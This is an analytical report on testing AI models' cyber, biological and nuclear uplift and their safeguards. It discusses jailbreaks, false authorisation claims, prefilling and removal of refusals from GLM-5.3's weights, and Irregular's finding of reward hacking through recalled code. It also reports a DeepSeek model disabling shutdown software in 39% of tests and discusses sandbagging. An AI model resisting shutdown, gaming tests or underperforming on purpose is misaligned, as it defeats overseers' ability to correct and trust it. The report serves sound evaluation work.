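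The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet alone (6.6%). The point estimate is that people with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have seriously hindered people or helped them considerably.

The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people finished in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would have needed roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold increase from 6.6%.

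Other results from the trial favour the models. Participants with models succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also did it about six days sooner on average. Across the four tasks after the introductory one, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. So the models seem to have helped people start and get further, even though they didn't help more people finish.

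Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of beginners could do such a task with the internet, about 14% could do it with the models, but the true figure could be from 7% to 26%. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. The models probably gave modest help and probably didn't triple a beginner's chances at a typical task.

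### Why exam scores and laboratory results can differ

The models available to participants included o3, which had scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the exam. A lack of virology knowledge in the models therefore probably doesn't explain the disappointing laboratory result. It is more likely that much of the knowledge the exam measured didn't reach participants in a form they could use.

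Some of the work depends on what biologists call tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by watching and practising. For example, someone trying to keep a sample sterile can't easily learn from a written answer that their hand is in the wrong place. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, and those with AI models rated it above any single model.

Participants also had trouble getting good answers. They averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% never gave a model an image to analyse. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

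Better training in using AI might have produced much more uplift, although all participants had received four hours of training, and those who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what more proficient users could achieve.

The result also applies to a particular generation of models. For most of the trial, participants used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and they got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, or can guide someone by looking at what they are doing, might help much more. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst a leading model could do. The trial also left out setting up a laboratory and getting the materials, which could be serious obstacles for a real attacker.

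All the models in the trial were American. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, o3 did slightly better on biology than DeepSeek's leading model at the time, so Chinese models from mid-2025 probably wouldn't have given participants much more help. That inference is reasonable for DeepSeek R1, but it gives little reason to think the same of Kimi K3, which came out a year later.

A lab could repeat the trial with Kimi K3, but not quickly. Judging by average attendance, participants spent more than 22,000 hours on the original, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. A lab that wants to warn people within weeks of a rival's release will have to rely on exams and expert judgement, and say that it hasn't measured uplift.

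### Willingness and competence in Chinese models

A model can help someone make a weapon only if it answers their questions and the answers are correct. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, points out that confident nonsense "carries no uplift". It could even set an attacker back by months. But much of the public evidence about Chinese models and biological weapons covers only whether the models will answer.

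CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI says this benchmark assesses "compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a model could do badly on the safeguards test by giving detailed but completely wrong answers.

GLM-5.2's score on GPQA-Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, makes it unlikely that its answers were all nonsense. It scored 91.4%, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9% and a little below GPT-5.5's 95.5%. This general scientific ability makes it more plausible that the model has dangerous knowledge, but does not show how much practical help it could give. CAISI's report contains no test of whether the model knows the biology most relevant to weapons.

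Mindgard's findings about Kimi have the same limitation. The company got past the refusals of Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm and found that the models would discuss biological weapons and suggest further ideas. Mint reports that Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work, so the results don't show that Kimi would help someone make a weapon, though they do give Moonshot a good reason to improve its safeguards. Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard.

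*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) likewise reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards almost every time, including on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Dario Amodei criticized DeepSeek's answers about bioweapons in 2025, but his criticism also does not show how much those answers would have helped an attacker.

The Next Web reports that SaferAI's assessment of GLM-5.2 found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. This is more worrying than a lack of refusals alone, because the model also seemed fairly capable. But doing biology tasks on a computer is different from enabling a beginner to do them in a laboratory, and a gap of a few months doesn't show whether help from any of these models is dangerous.

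For an open-weight model, competence matters more than refusals. An attacker can remove refusals from a downloaded copy, but can't so easily add knowledge that the model lacks. A competent model that refuses every question may therefore be a greater threat than an incompetent one that answers everything. Refusal counts can also mislead because a model may say it can't help and then supply part of the answer, as SecureBio found GPT-5.5 sometimes did.

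Tests of whether a model will answer harmful requests are common because they are easy to run. In a pilot described in the Combating Terrorism Center commentary, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, using one prompt at a time with no follow-up. Checking the accuracy of thousands of answers about biological weapons would take far more specialist time and require access to sensitive information.

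At least one assessment comes from a Chinese developer. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, sorts risk into three zones: green for manageable risk, yellow for risk that calls for stronger protections and controlled release, and red for risk at which development or release should stop. In its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the lab reports that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models it tested on biological and chemical risks.

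This conclusion is cautious, since failing to rule out a risk doesn't show that it exists. Shanghai AI Lab says that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Its report is from July 2025, so it can't settle whether Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 belongs in the yellow zone. But it shows that American companies with Chinese competitors aren't the only ones concerned about these risks.

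### Chemical and nuclear weapons

Developers often put chemical and biological weapons in the same risk category, but the obstacles differ. A chemical agent doesn't reproduce, so an attacker may need to make and handle much more of it. Getting controlled ingredients and avoiding an accident could be harder than learning the theory. A good score on a chemistry exam is weak evidence that a model could help with either, and a biology trial like Hong and colleagues' can't provide the missing evidence because it tests different practical skills.

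There is also less public evidence on chemical uplift than on biological uplift. Reflection AI rated its own model, Beam, as adding little chemical risk compared with other open-weight models. Even if that rating is correct, it doesn't show how much the other models help. A controlled trial using safe substitute tasks in chemistry could measure this directly, but the lab would need to choose the tasks carefully, because a task that is safe enough for beginners may leave out what makes the real one difficult.

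A private group's biggest obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is usually getting the nuclear material, which governments guard closely and written advice can't supply. A government that already has the material and trained engineers might gain more from a capable model, but it is a very different user from the beginner in most biological threat models. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, need separate tests because they require different materials and skills.

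A private lab also can't design a realistic test for nuclear uplift alone. Much of the relevant information is secret, so its staff may not know the correct answers, and they couldn't publish them if they did. Anthropic has therefore worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier, a program that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

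The classifier helps Anthropic monitor what people ask Claude, but its accuracy doesn't measure how much nuclear help Claude could give. The partnership is still a useful example for capability testing, because the agency has knowledge that private evaluators lack.

Government specialists could run an open-weight Chinese model inside a classified facility and test it there without its developer's permission. They couldn't safely send the same test questions to a model hosted in Beijing. Publishing the weights makes this kind of test possible, but it also makes the model harder to control.

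### What testers have to keep secret

Secrecy affects biology tests too. CAISI says its cyber safeguards benchmark contains 30 requests and describes the kinds of activity they cover, but for biology it says only that it used a private set of selected sensitive questions. SecureBio's published example of a partial refusal replaces the harmful goal and the useful parts of the answer with square brackets. Hong and colleagues had biosecurity, virology and national-security experts assess the risks of publishing their trial and authorise its release.

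These precautions are sensible, because a detailed report on how a model could help make a weapon might help someone make one. Labs can usually publish less of a test the more closely it resembles the real threat. Keeping questions private also makes developers less likely to train models on the answers, but it means readers can't tell whether the questions were realistic, whether the marking was correct, or whether a supposedly dangerous answer was already in a textbook.

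Labs can reduce this problem by having several testers use the same private questions. Some comparison is already possible because SecureBio has used its exams on GPT-5.5 and Reflection AI has used them on Chinese models. A lab can also publish a full trial on harmless tasks and give the more sensitive results to a government institute. Readers would have to trust the institute about the most dangerous material, but they could check much of the reasoning from the public trial.

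## Testing the safeguards of a model anyone can download

Capability tests measure what a model could do for an attacker, while safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get the model to do it. A safeguard test can ask three questions:

- Does the model refuse a plainly harmful request?
- Does it still refuse when someone disguises the request or uses some other trick?
- Can someone who has the weights remove the refusals altogether?

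A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 refused most requests that were plainly malicious, but testers got both models to work on attacks.

### Plain requests and public jailbreaks

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, such as planning an attack, writing an exploit or evading defences. Many cyber tasks have legitimate uses, so each request clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and reported the results of the most effective one for each model. Even with the most effective jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most requests.

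A model can comply with a disguised request and still write nothing useful, so CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the responses contained. The best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's responses, perhaps because the disguise made the request harder to answer well.

The safeguard tests used only public jailbreaks, so the results probably make the model look somewhat safer than it is. Developers can train a model to resist jailbreaks that are already public, but an attacker can look for new ones. CAISI saw this difference in its separate tests of agent hijacking. No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2, but when an automated system searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for less time than the American models did.

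An attacker can also try every jailbreak on the same request, not just the one with the best average. If each of the 30 worked 5% of the time, independently of the others, trying them all would get an answer about 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). Jailbreaks tend to fail on the same requests, so the true figure would be lower, but could still be far above 5%.

### Why GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit

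CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench and counted how many messages it completed before refusing. It never refused. Ten tasks are too few to rule out occasional refusals, since a model that refused 26% of such tasks would still accept all ten about one time in 20. Even so, the contrast with the malicious questions is clear.

The framing of the requests probably explains much of it. An ExploitBench task requires an exploit but names no victim and states no criminal purpose. Security researchers also build exploits, to find out how serious a flaw is. If GLM-5.2's refusals depend mainly on a request's stated purpose rather than on what someone could do with the result, it would refuse the questions and accept the tasks. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when a request isn't overtly malicious. This is a serious weakness,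 because an attacker has no reason to state a malicious purpose.

Framing may not be the whole explanation, because the tests also differed in form. The malicious requests each called for a single answer, while an exploit task can take hundreds of steps, most of which look like ordinary debugging. Training could matter too. Axios reports that Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, where refusing would presumably have earned no reward. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 similarly, the model may have learnt to carry on with any task that looks like an exercise. To isolate the effect of framing, a tester would have to give the model the same exploit task twice, once with a stated criminal purpose and once without.

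Help Net Security reported that GLM-5.3 did not refuse any tasks in Irregular's tests. This is further evidence that these models readily do offensive work when someone presents it as a technical task.

Z.ai could train its models to refuse all exploit work, but this would also block defenders, as Claude's safeguards did when Hugging Face was investigating the attack on its servers. A test with only harmful requests can't detect this problem, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A good safeguard test would include legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones, and report how often the model refuses each kind.

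### Getting past GLM-5.3's refusals

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with a direct malicious request and then under three conditions meant to get past its refusals. Kumari reports how often the model engaged with the harmful work:

| Condition | GLM-5.3 engaged | What an attacker needs | Can a Claude customer try it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct malicious request | Refused | Access to the model | Yes |
| False claim that the work is an authorised security exercise | 64% | Access to the model | Yes |
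| Prefilling, or supplying part of the model's reasoning in advance | 92% | Control over the model's reasoning text | Only if the service allows it |
| Refusal removal | 100% | The weights, or someone else's altered copy | No |

Fasano and colleagues found that none of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

The 100% figure applies to a copy of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic had altered. The version Z.ai released engaged 64% or 92% of the time, depending on the technique. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* points out that these are separate conditions, and that the results don't mean people can always get past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

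A model that engages with a task may also fail to complete it. If GLM-5.3 engaged in 64% of attempts and built a complete exploit in 12% of those, as it did on ExploitBench, an attacker would get an exploit from about 8% of attempts.

But an attacker can try again after a refusal. If attempts were independent, a model that engaged 64% of the time would engage at least once in two attempts 87% of the time, and at least once in three attempts 95% of the time. Someone running a private copy can keep trying without anyone noticing, so the same refusal rate gives much less protection once people can download the model.

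False claims of authorisation are hard for any developer to handle, because penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, can truthfully make the same claim. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen that it had designed its safeguards to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate uses, including authorised security testing. Some of the 64% may therefore be behaviour that Z.ai would want if the claim were true. A model usually can't check such a claim from the conversation alone, but a company that hosts the model can check who the customer is.

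### The cost of removing refusals

Anthropic also removed GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its weights, a technique known as abliteration. ITmedia reports that this took about 2,200 GPU-hours and about $4,400 in computing, or $2 an hour. At the $3.79 an hour that Tom's Hardware gives for renting an Nvidia H200, 2,200 hours would cost about $8,300. According to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, the researchers had no previous experience with the technique. But they were professional AI researchers, so a criminal with little technical training might need more time or fail.

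The alteration removed most of the model's refusals. Anthropic measured refusals on three public sets of harmful requests. Kumari reports that the refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% on one set and 2% on another. ITmedia identifies these two as JailbreakBench and HarmBench, and gives 12% for the third, StrongREJECT. Tom's Hardware reports a single figure of 6% for GLM-5.3, which may be the average of the three, and 14% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

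ITmedia reports that the altered copy did about as well as the original on science, and that its scores on some of the cyber tests fell by only a few per cent. This matters because removing refusals would be less useful to an attacker if it also damaged the model's abilities. OpenAI had a similar result when it retrained gpt-oss. Two developers' models, altered by different methods, both lost their refusals and kept most of their skill, so the weakness probably isn't unique to Z.ai.

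Once others had published altered copies, an attacker could download one for free instead of spending $4,400 to remove the model's refusals. The copy might work badly or contain something harmful, and the attacker would still need hardware to run it. The full model needs an eight-chip cluster, which $4,400 rents for only about six days. Even an attacker who paid to remove the refusals would therefore spend more on running the model if they used it for weeks.

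### Comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude

Anthropic's comparison is fair if it is meant to show which released product is easier to misuse. An attacker can download GLM-5.3 and alter it, which a customer can't do with Claude. Keeping the weights private is itself a safeguard, and Anthropic deserves credit for it.

But the comparison is much weaker evidence of how well each company trained its model to refuse. Claude's customers can't train away its refusals because they don't have its weights. If they had them, they probably could. OpenAI trained away the refusals of o3, one of its own closed models, in the gpt-oss study. Anthropic could run the same experiment on Claude and publish the result.

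Prefilling raises a similar problem. Anyone running their own copy of a model can control its reasoning text, but a hosted service can reject such input. If Claude's service rejects it, the attack fails because of the service, and testers can't tell whether Claude itself would have resisted.

The false claim of authorisation comes closest to a fair comparison of the two models' training, since any user of either model can make it. But a Claude customer's requests also pass through Anthropic's filters, which might stop some that Claude would have answered. On plain requests, the two companies' training may not differ much, since Tom's Hardware reports that the unaltered GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's models.

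CAISI's comparisons have the same limitation. CAISI wanted its safeguard tests to match what people actually use, so it tested the American models with the filters that the public gets and GLM-5.2 with no filters, as if someone had downloaded it and run it themselves. Some of the gap between them on the sensitive biology questions may therefore come from the filters.

A lab could separate the effects with two more tests:

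- **The models alone.** It would run Claude without its filters and GLM-5.3 from the downloaded weights, using the same requests and the same disguises. A large difference would then be good evidence about training.
- **The hosted services.** It would test Claude as Anthropic sells it against GLM-5.3 as Z.ai hosts it, with both companies' filters on. This would show whether Z.ai's request screening works.

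The two tests would show whether Z.ai could fix the problem with better training and filters, or only by keeping the weights private. They would not replace Anthropic's comparison, because a careful attacker would choose the downloaded copy.

Claude can still be misused, even though these attacks failed on it. Fasano and colleagues describe the techniques as simple, and someone determined to misuse Claude would try others. Anthropic's own misuse reports describe cyber operations by people who used its hosted models until the company stopped them.

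### Whether refusals matter in an open-weight model

CAISI's safeguard tests measure how easily someone can misuse a model by prompting alone, so CAISI calls the results a lower bound. It says that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. Testing refusals may therefore seem pointless, and the Lawfare article that urges governments to put less effort into guardrails predicts that everyone will have a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their own computer.

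This argument is largely right for a capable and determined attacker. A tester who wants to know what an extortion group could do with GLM-5.3 should assume that the model will refuse nothing. Whether the released copy complies 64% or 20% of the time would then hardly affect the risk.

GLM-5.3's refusals made misuse take slightly more effort, but only briefly. A cost of $4,400 might deter a casual user for a few days, until a free altered copy appeared.

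Refusals matter more when people use the model through a hosting company, because these users can't change its weights. Hosts vary in how much protection they add. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running that model have to manage access controls, logging and monitoring themselves. One company may do this well, while another may offer an altered copy because customers want fewer refusals.

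A refusal test can also show how much care the developer took. The Chinese models in CAISI's biology test all ran without added filters, so GLM-5.2's lower rate of answering probably reflects its training. The result is weak evidence of anything more, because refusing openly malicious requests is the easiest part of safeguarding a model, and a developer could train specifically for the public tests.

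GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests on two public benchmarks, so Anthropic's claim that Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse" is too strong when applied to casual users who ask openly for harmful help. The claim is much closer to the truth for anyone willing to lie to the model or download an altered copy. A lab can make this difference clear by publishing both the released model's refusal rates and the cyber and biology scores of a copy with its refusals removed.

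### Z.ai's own safeguards

Most of Z.ai's precautions with GLM-5.3 depended on controlling access to the model. Baptista and Chen report that, during the two weeks before it released the weights, Z.ai gave selected partners access and said it would expand this group "through a consistent and responsible process". Axios adds that the security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also announced Open Source Shield, an initiative to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model for defensive work.

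The delay gave those partners a head start in finding and fixing flaws, and those fixes remain in place. The other precautions became much less effective when Z.ai released the weights, because request screening and the "trusted access" programme for verified users do not apply to downloaded copies. Z.ai could in principle have left the most sensitive cyber functions out of the public weights, but the released model still completed some of Irregular's simulated attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary and contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models.

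The model's MIT licence adds almost no protection. It lets people use, alter and redistribute the software for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice, so it doesn't forbid publishing a copy with the refusals removed. A stricter licence wouldn't stop a criminal, but it could constrain legitimate businesses. For example, Z.ai could have required hosting companies to screen requests and forbidden them to offer altered copies. Large hosts would probably comply, and they are the ones that can offer the model cheaply to many people.

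Z.ai also has not shown that GLM-5.3 itself became any safer in the two weeks between its launch on 14 August and the release of its weights. The model card lists results on 16 benchmarks, three of them for cyber ability, but none for refusals or resistance to jailbreaks. Z.ai could have run the same refusal and jailbreak tests on the launch version and the released weights, and published both sets of results.

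## Checking that a score reflects real ability

A lab can set a model up well, deal with its refusals and mark every answer correctly, and still get a misleading score. The model may have memorised the answers, or its developer may have trained it for that particular test. Either would usually make it look more capable than it is. A model may also detect that it is being tested and do worse than it could, which makes it look less capable.

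### Answers recalled from memory

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid in tests built on open-source software, because developers train their models on large amounts of public code. Help Net Security reports that it affected one of Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3, in which the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Irregular's researchers reviewed transcripts of successful runs with help from an AI agent, and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the runs they reviewed.

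Memorization is especially likely to inflate scores on tests that use planted flaws, because a model that remembers the original code can find the flaw by comparing that code with the version it was given. An unknown flaw in a real program is usually in every published copy, so there is no clean version to compare. The test therefore probably overstates how well GLM-5.3 would find unknown flaws.

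The 80% figure includes runs in which the recalled code gave the model an early clue and runs in which it supported a finding the model had already reached, so it doesn't show that four-fifths of the successes were false. Suppose a model finds 30 of 100 planted flaws and recall contributes to 24 of those successes. Without recall, its score could be anywhere from 6, if it needed the recalled code all 24 times, to 30, if it never needed it. To find out how much recall mattered, a tester would have to plant similar flaws in code the model has never seen and compare the success rates.

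Recall can also help a real attacker. Many organisations run old software with flaws that newer versions fix, and a model that has memorised the fixed code may detect that the fix is missing. This is useful to a criminal group that attacks hospitals whose equipment is outdated, so a tester who subtracted recall from the score would understate the risk. However, the group could often find the same fix online, so the model may save it time without making new attacks possible.

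Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't limited to Chinese models. A comparison can still be unfair if one developer had more opportunity to train its model on the test. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 three months after ExploitBench came out, so it could have trained the model on the published benchmark, which Anthropic could not have done with Mythos Preview. The timing doesn't show that Z.ai did so, but it is another reason to give more weight to Anthropic's browser trial.

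Neither cutting off internet access nor telling a model not to use its memory reliably stops it from recalling answers. Z.ai's model card says that GLM-5.3 had no web tools when it took the CyberGym test, so it couldn't look up answers, but it could still remember them. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to use its memory, but the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, in which a model produces the expected answer by bypassing a rule that the test depends on. It warns that developers who reward these answers in training may reinforce the rule-breaking.

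### Newer flaws and transcripts

A better check for memorisation is to use flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, because the model can't have memorised reports of them. Cheng and colleagues did this at Anthropic with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. They chose 12 exploits reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training cut-off date for any of the models they compared. In simulation, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, taking $35 million.

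The same 12 contracts would be a poor test of GLM-5.3, which came out in August and may have been trained on material about them. The tester would need exploits newer than the model's training data, but the developer may not disclose when that data ends, and later stages of training can include more recent material than the first. If the weights are open, the tester can download the model and use flaws that become public afterwards, because the downloaded copy doesn't change. Epoch AI's Firefox trial had this advantage, since it used browser versions released after GLM-5.3's weights.

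A tester can also ask the model to find flaws that nobody knows about, as Anthropic did. A failure is then hard to interpret, because the tester may not know whether there was anything to find. Tests with known answers are better for measuring how often a model succeeds.

The tester should also read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the results. Irregular's memory finding came from reading transcripts, and a list of correct answers would not have revealed it. ExploitBench uses a program to scan the transcripts for signs of cheating. Anthropic also gave its Claude transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. But 410 attempts of up to 300 turns each could produce 123,000 turns, far too many for a person to read carefully. Testers therefore rely partly on software or other models, which can make mistakes. A model can also use remembered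 code without writing that it remembers it.

Sometimes a model's answer is itself evidence that the model didn't rely on memory. For one Chrome flaw in ExploitBench, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, a co-author of the benchmark, had once discussed the same approach privately with another exploit writer, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He said there was no public information on the technique. The model therefore probably didn't recall a published exploit for this flaw, but the other 40 flaws need their own check.

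### Training for public tests

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without giving it the answers, for example by having it practise on similar tasks, or by trying several versions and releasing the one that scores best. If what GLM-5.3 learnt from practising cyber tasks also works on real software, its higher scores reflect a real ability. They are misleading only if the improvement is mostly confined to tasks that look like the test.

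GLM-5.2's coding results raise this suspicion. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it significantly below the older Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote itself. Models taking PortBench have to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. CAISI also ran SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which models fix reported problems in existing software. Its table of scores includes Opus 4.8 but not Opus 4.6:

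| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and 36 on the unpublished one, PortBench. We would expect this if Z.ai had trained the model for public tests. But Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 26 points lower on PortBench, so a large difference doesn't prove this unless Anthropic did much the same. The two tests require different skills, and some models may be worse at rewriting whole programs than at fixing problems in existing ones.

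PortBench is therefore good evidence that Z.ai's claim doesn't apply to all coding, but weaker evidence of why it doesn't. To isolate the effect of training for the test, someone would have to write new tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones. If, for example, GLM-5.2 fell from 75% to 55% on the new tasks while GPT-5.5 fell from 81% to 77%, a difference in skills would be unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's extra 16-point drop.

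Anthropic's internal binary-exploitation benchmark helps check whether a model's cyber ability comes only from practice on public benchmarks. GLM-5.3 solved a few tasks there that Kumari says Claude Opus 4.6 failed, which suggests that GLM-5.3's ability doesn't come only from such practice. CAISI's two main cyber tests of GLM-5.2, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, don't provide this check because both are public.

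### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer might send a leading model millions of requests and use the answers as training examples. The resulting model could learn to imitate answers to common kinds of questions without learning to handle unfamiliar ones. It would then do well on familiar benchmarks but worse than expected on other tasks.

The White House made this argument about Chinese models in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the White House alleged that foreign entities, mainly in China, used proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models on an industrial scale. It claimed that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable "on select benchmarks".

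The next day, security researcher Lebovic (2026) published a reply, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. He compared GLM-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, the model Z.ai had allegedly distilled it from, on ten private scenarios. These were built on unpublished flaws his team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 did better overall. Since the flaws weren't public, memorization and training for public tests are unlikely explanations.

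In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo also found that GLM-5.1 matched Opus at finding bugs, although open-weight models generally trailed Opus on harder software. GLM-5.1 and GLM-5 share a base model, so Iozzo attributes much of the difference between models to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach particular skills. Post-training could include distillation, practice on cyber tasks or both.

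These results are good evidence against the idea that a distilled model is always worse than the original outside well-known benchmarks. They don't show that GLM-5.1 matched all of Opus 4.6's abilities, which is what the memorandum denied. Lebovic acknowledges that ten scenarios don't represent everything the models can do, and says the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM-5.1. He also thinks the White House's claim was true a few months earlier. Alibaba's large Qwen 3.5 model scored well on public benchmarks but very badly on his private test, while its successor often beat Opus 4.6.

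Other tests suggest GLM-5.2's main weakness was in long tasks. UK AISI found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 in simulated networks. Irregular likewise found that it had comparable technical depth on short tasks but was less reliable and less successful at completing an attack. Distillation could produce this pattern, since copying individual answers may not teach a model to recover from a mistake 200 steps into an attack. A developer's lack of computing power or good training environments could also produce it.

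A score can't show where an ability came from, and none of these tests establishes that Z.ai distilled an American model. Axios reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but this is unproven. An ability's origin matters much less for judging misuse than whether the ability holds up on new tasks. The origin matters more for predicting future models, because blocking fraudulent accounts might slow Chinese developers down if they depend heavily on American models' answers.

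### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The clues can be obvious, such as a hacking puzzle with instructions to find a hidden flag, or a simulated company with no employees using its computers.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 and cautioned in October 2026 that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, so its behaviour might not fully reflect normal use. Geo News (2026) reports that, when warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The 39% could be too low if recognising the test made the model more careful, or too high if the model resisted because it thought the shutdown was an exercise.

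Fangcun studied how the model behaves, so its caution isn't evidence that the model hid any cyber or biological ability. In a capability test, a model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes how well the model performs. Recognition could raise the score, because a model may be more willing to build an exploit if it thinks the task is an exercise. It could also lower the score if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

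A developer could train a model to underperform on tests, but most currently have little reason to. Z.ai, for example, advertised GLM-5.3's high cyber scores. If governments began restricting models that scored above a certain level, a developer might want its model to look weaker in official tests. A model might also learn to underperform without anyone intending it, for example if its training discouraged it from showing dangerous knowledge.

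Crude underperformance is fairly easy to spot. On 100 questions with four choices each, a model that knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. Its chance of getting ten or fewer right is below one in 1,000, so a score of eight suggests that the model being tested knows some of the answers and is avoiding them. A model that imitated a slightly weaker one would be much harder to catch. The tester could present the same task once as a test and once as ordinary work, and check whether the scores differ. Matching scores wouldn't rule out underperformance, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

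### Looking for hidden ability in open weights

A tester who has the model's weights can go beyond changing the prompt, and the most useful option is probably to train the model further. If a model can already build exploits but underperforms in tests, a few correct examples may be enough to bring out that ability. Teaching the skill to a model that lacks it should take much more training. The tester would train the model on some tasks, test it on others, and measure how much and how quickly the score rises.

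OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss is also a check of this kind. Extra practice at hacking barely improved the model's performance, so it probably didn't have much hidden hacking ability. GLM-5.3 also didn't prove much better at hacking after Anthropic removed its refusals, but this is weaker evidence, because removing them might have left a separate habit of underperforming in place.

Further training has its own difficulties:

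- **The tester needs correct answers.** A program can check whether an exploit works, so the model can learn from its own successful attempts. In biology, specialists might have to write and check the examples.
- **Honest models improve too.** A higher score after training may mean that the model learnt something new. Giving the same training to a model that the tester trusts would help to separate the two explanations.
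- **The training may be too weak.** If the score doesn't move, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have used too few examples or poor ones.

For a misuse test, it may not matter whether training revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one. An attacker who has the weights could do the same training, so the higher score is the relevant one. The distinction matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model with important work.

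The tester can also look for patterns in the model's internal activity that appear in tests but not in ordinary work. Such a pattern could show that the model distinguishes the two. To show that this affects its performance, the tester would have to suppress the pattern and see whether the score rises.

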